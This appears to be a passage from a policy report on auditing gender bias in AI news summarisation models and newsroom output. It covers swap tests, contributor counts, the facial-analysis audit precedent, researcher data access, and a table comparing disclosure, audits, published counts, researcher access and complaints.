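The strongest evidence that publicity changes AI products comes from facial analysis software rather than news. An earlier audit had named Microsoft, IBM and Face++ as companies whose software often misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women from photographs. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) found that all three released new versions within seven months, and that their error rates for those women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. Two companies that the first audit had not named had error rates of 23% and 31% for the same group. The named companies may have been improving their software anyway, but the contrast suggests that naming them helped. An audit of news models might have less effect, because a stereotype in an article is harder to define than a mistake about a person's gender in a photograph.

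Such an audit needn't take long. Running 683 articles in a male and a female version, as Mekky and colleagues did, produces 1,366 summaries. At a minute each, a person could check whether they name the main character in about 23 hours. Counting the people in published stories takes longer. A newsroom needs 1,735 articles per period to detect a three-point fall in women's share, and counting by hand at two minutes per article would take about 58 hours per period.

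Developers should run the swap test, because fixing a fault in the model fixes it for every newsroom that uses it. They should repeat the test for each new version and in each language they sell to publishers. News organisations should measure bias in their own output, since a developer can't see which sources a reporter phoned or what an editor restored. Without any new law, regulators could begin by asking platforms that must already submit yearly risk assessments to include swap test results for news summaries.

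Outside researchers need access to data to check these figures. Under the DSA, approved researchers can ask the largest platforms for internal data to study systemic risks. Openness about training also helps. Gadhia and colleagues could trace the shift towards female characters through each stage of OLMo 3's training only because its developers had released those stages.

| Option | Evidence that it works | Cost and main weakness |
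|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Weak for readers, since warnings and AI notices changed little in experiments. Could help auditors find AI text. | Very cheap. Doesn't show who is missing, and reviewed text needs no label. |
| Audits of models | Good that swap tests can detect bias. The face-analysis case suggests that publicity leads to fixes, but nobody has shown this for news. | About 23 hours of checking for 683 pairs. Misses faults that affect women and men equally, and the result expires with the model. |
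| Published counts | Moderate. BBC teams count their own contributors, but they volunteered, so their progress may not carry over. | About 58 hours per period by hand. Says nothing about portrayal, and small newspapers may have too few stories. |
| Access for researchers | Indirect. Open models have let researchers see where in training a bias changes. | High for companies, which must protect users' data and trade secrets. Results can take years. |
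| Complaints | Good for visible faults, as with Microsoft's poll and the Clarkson column. | Cheap for the publisher until a complaint arrives. Readers can't complain about a woman they don't know was there. |
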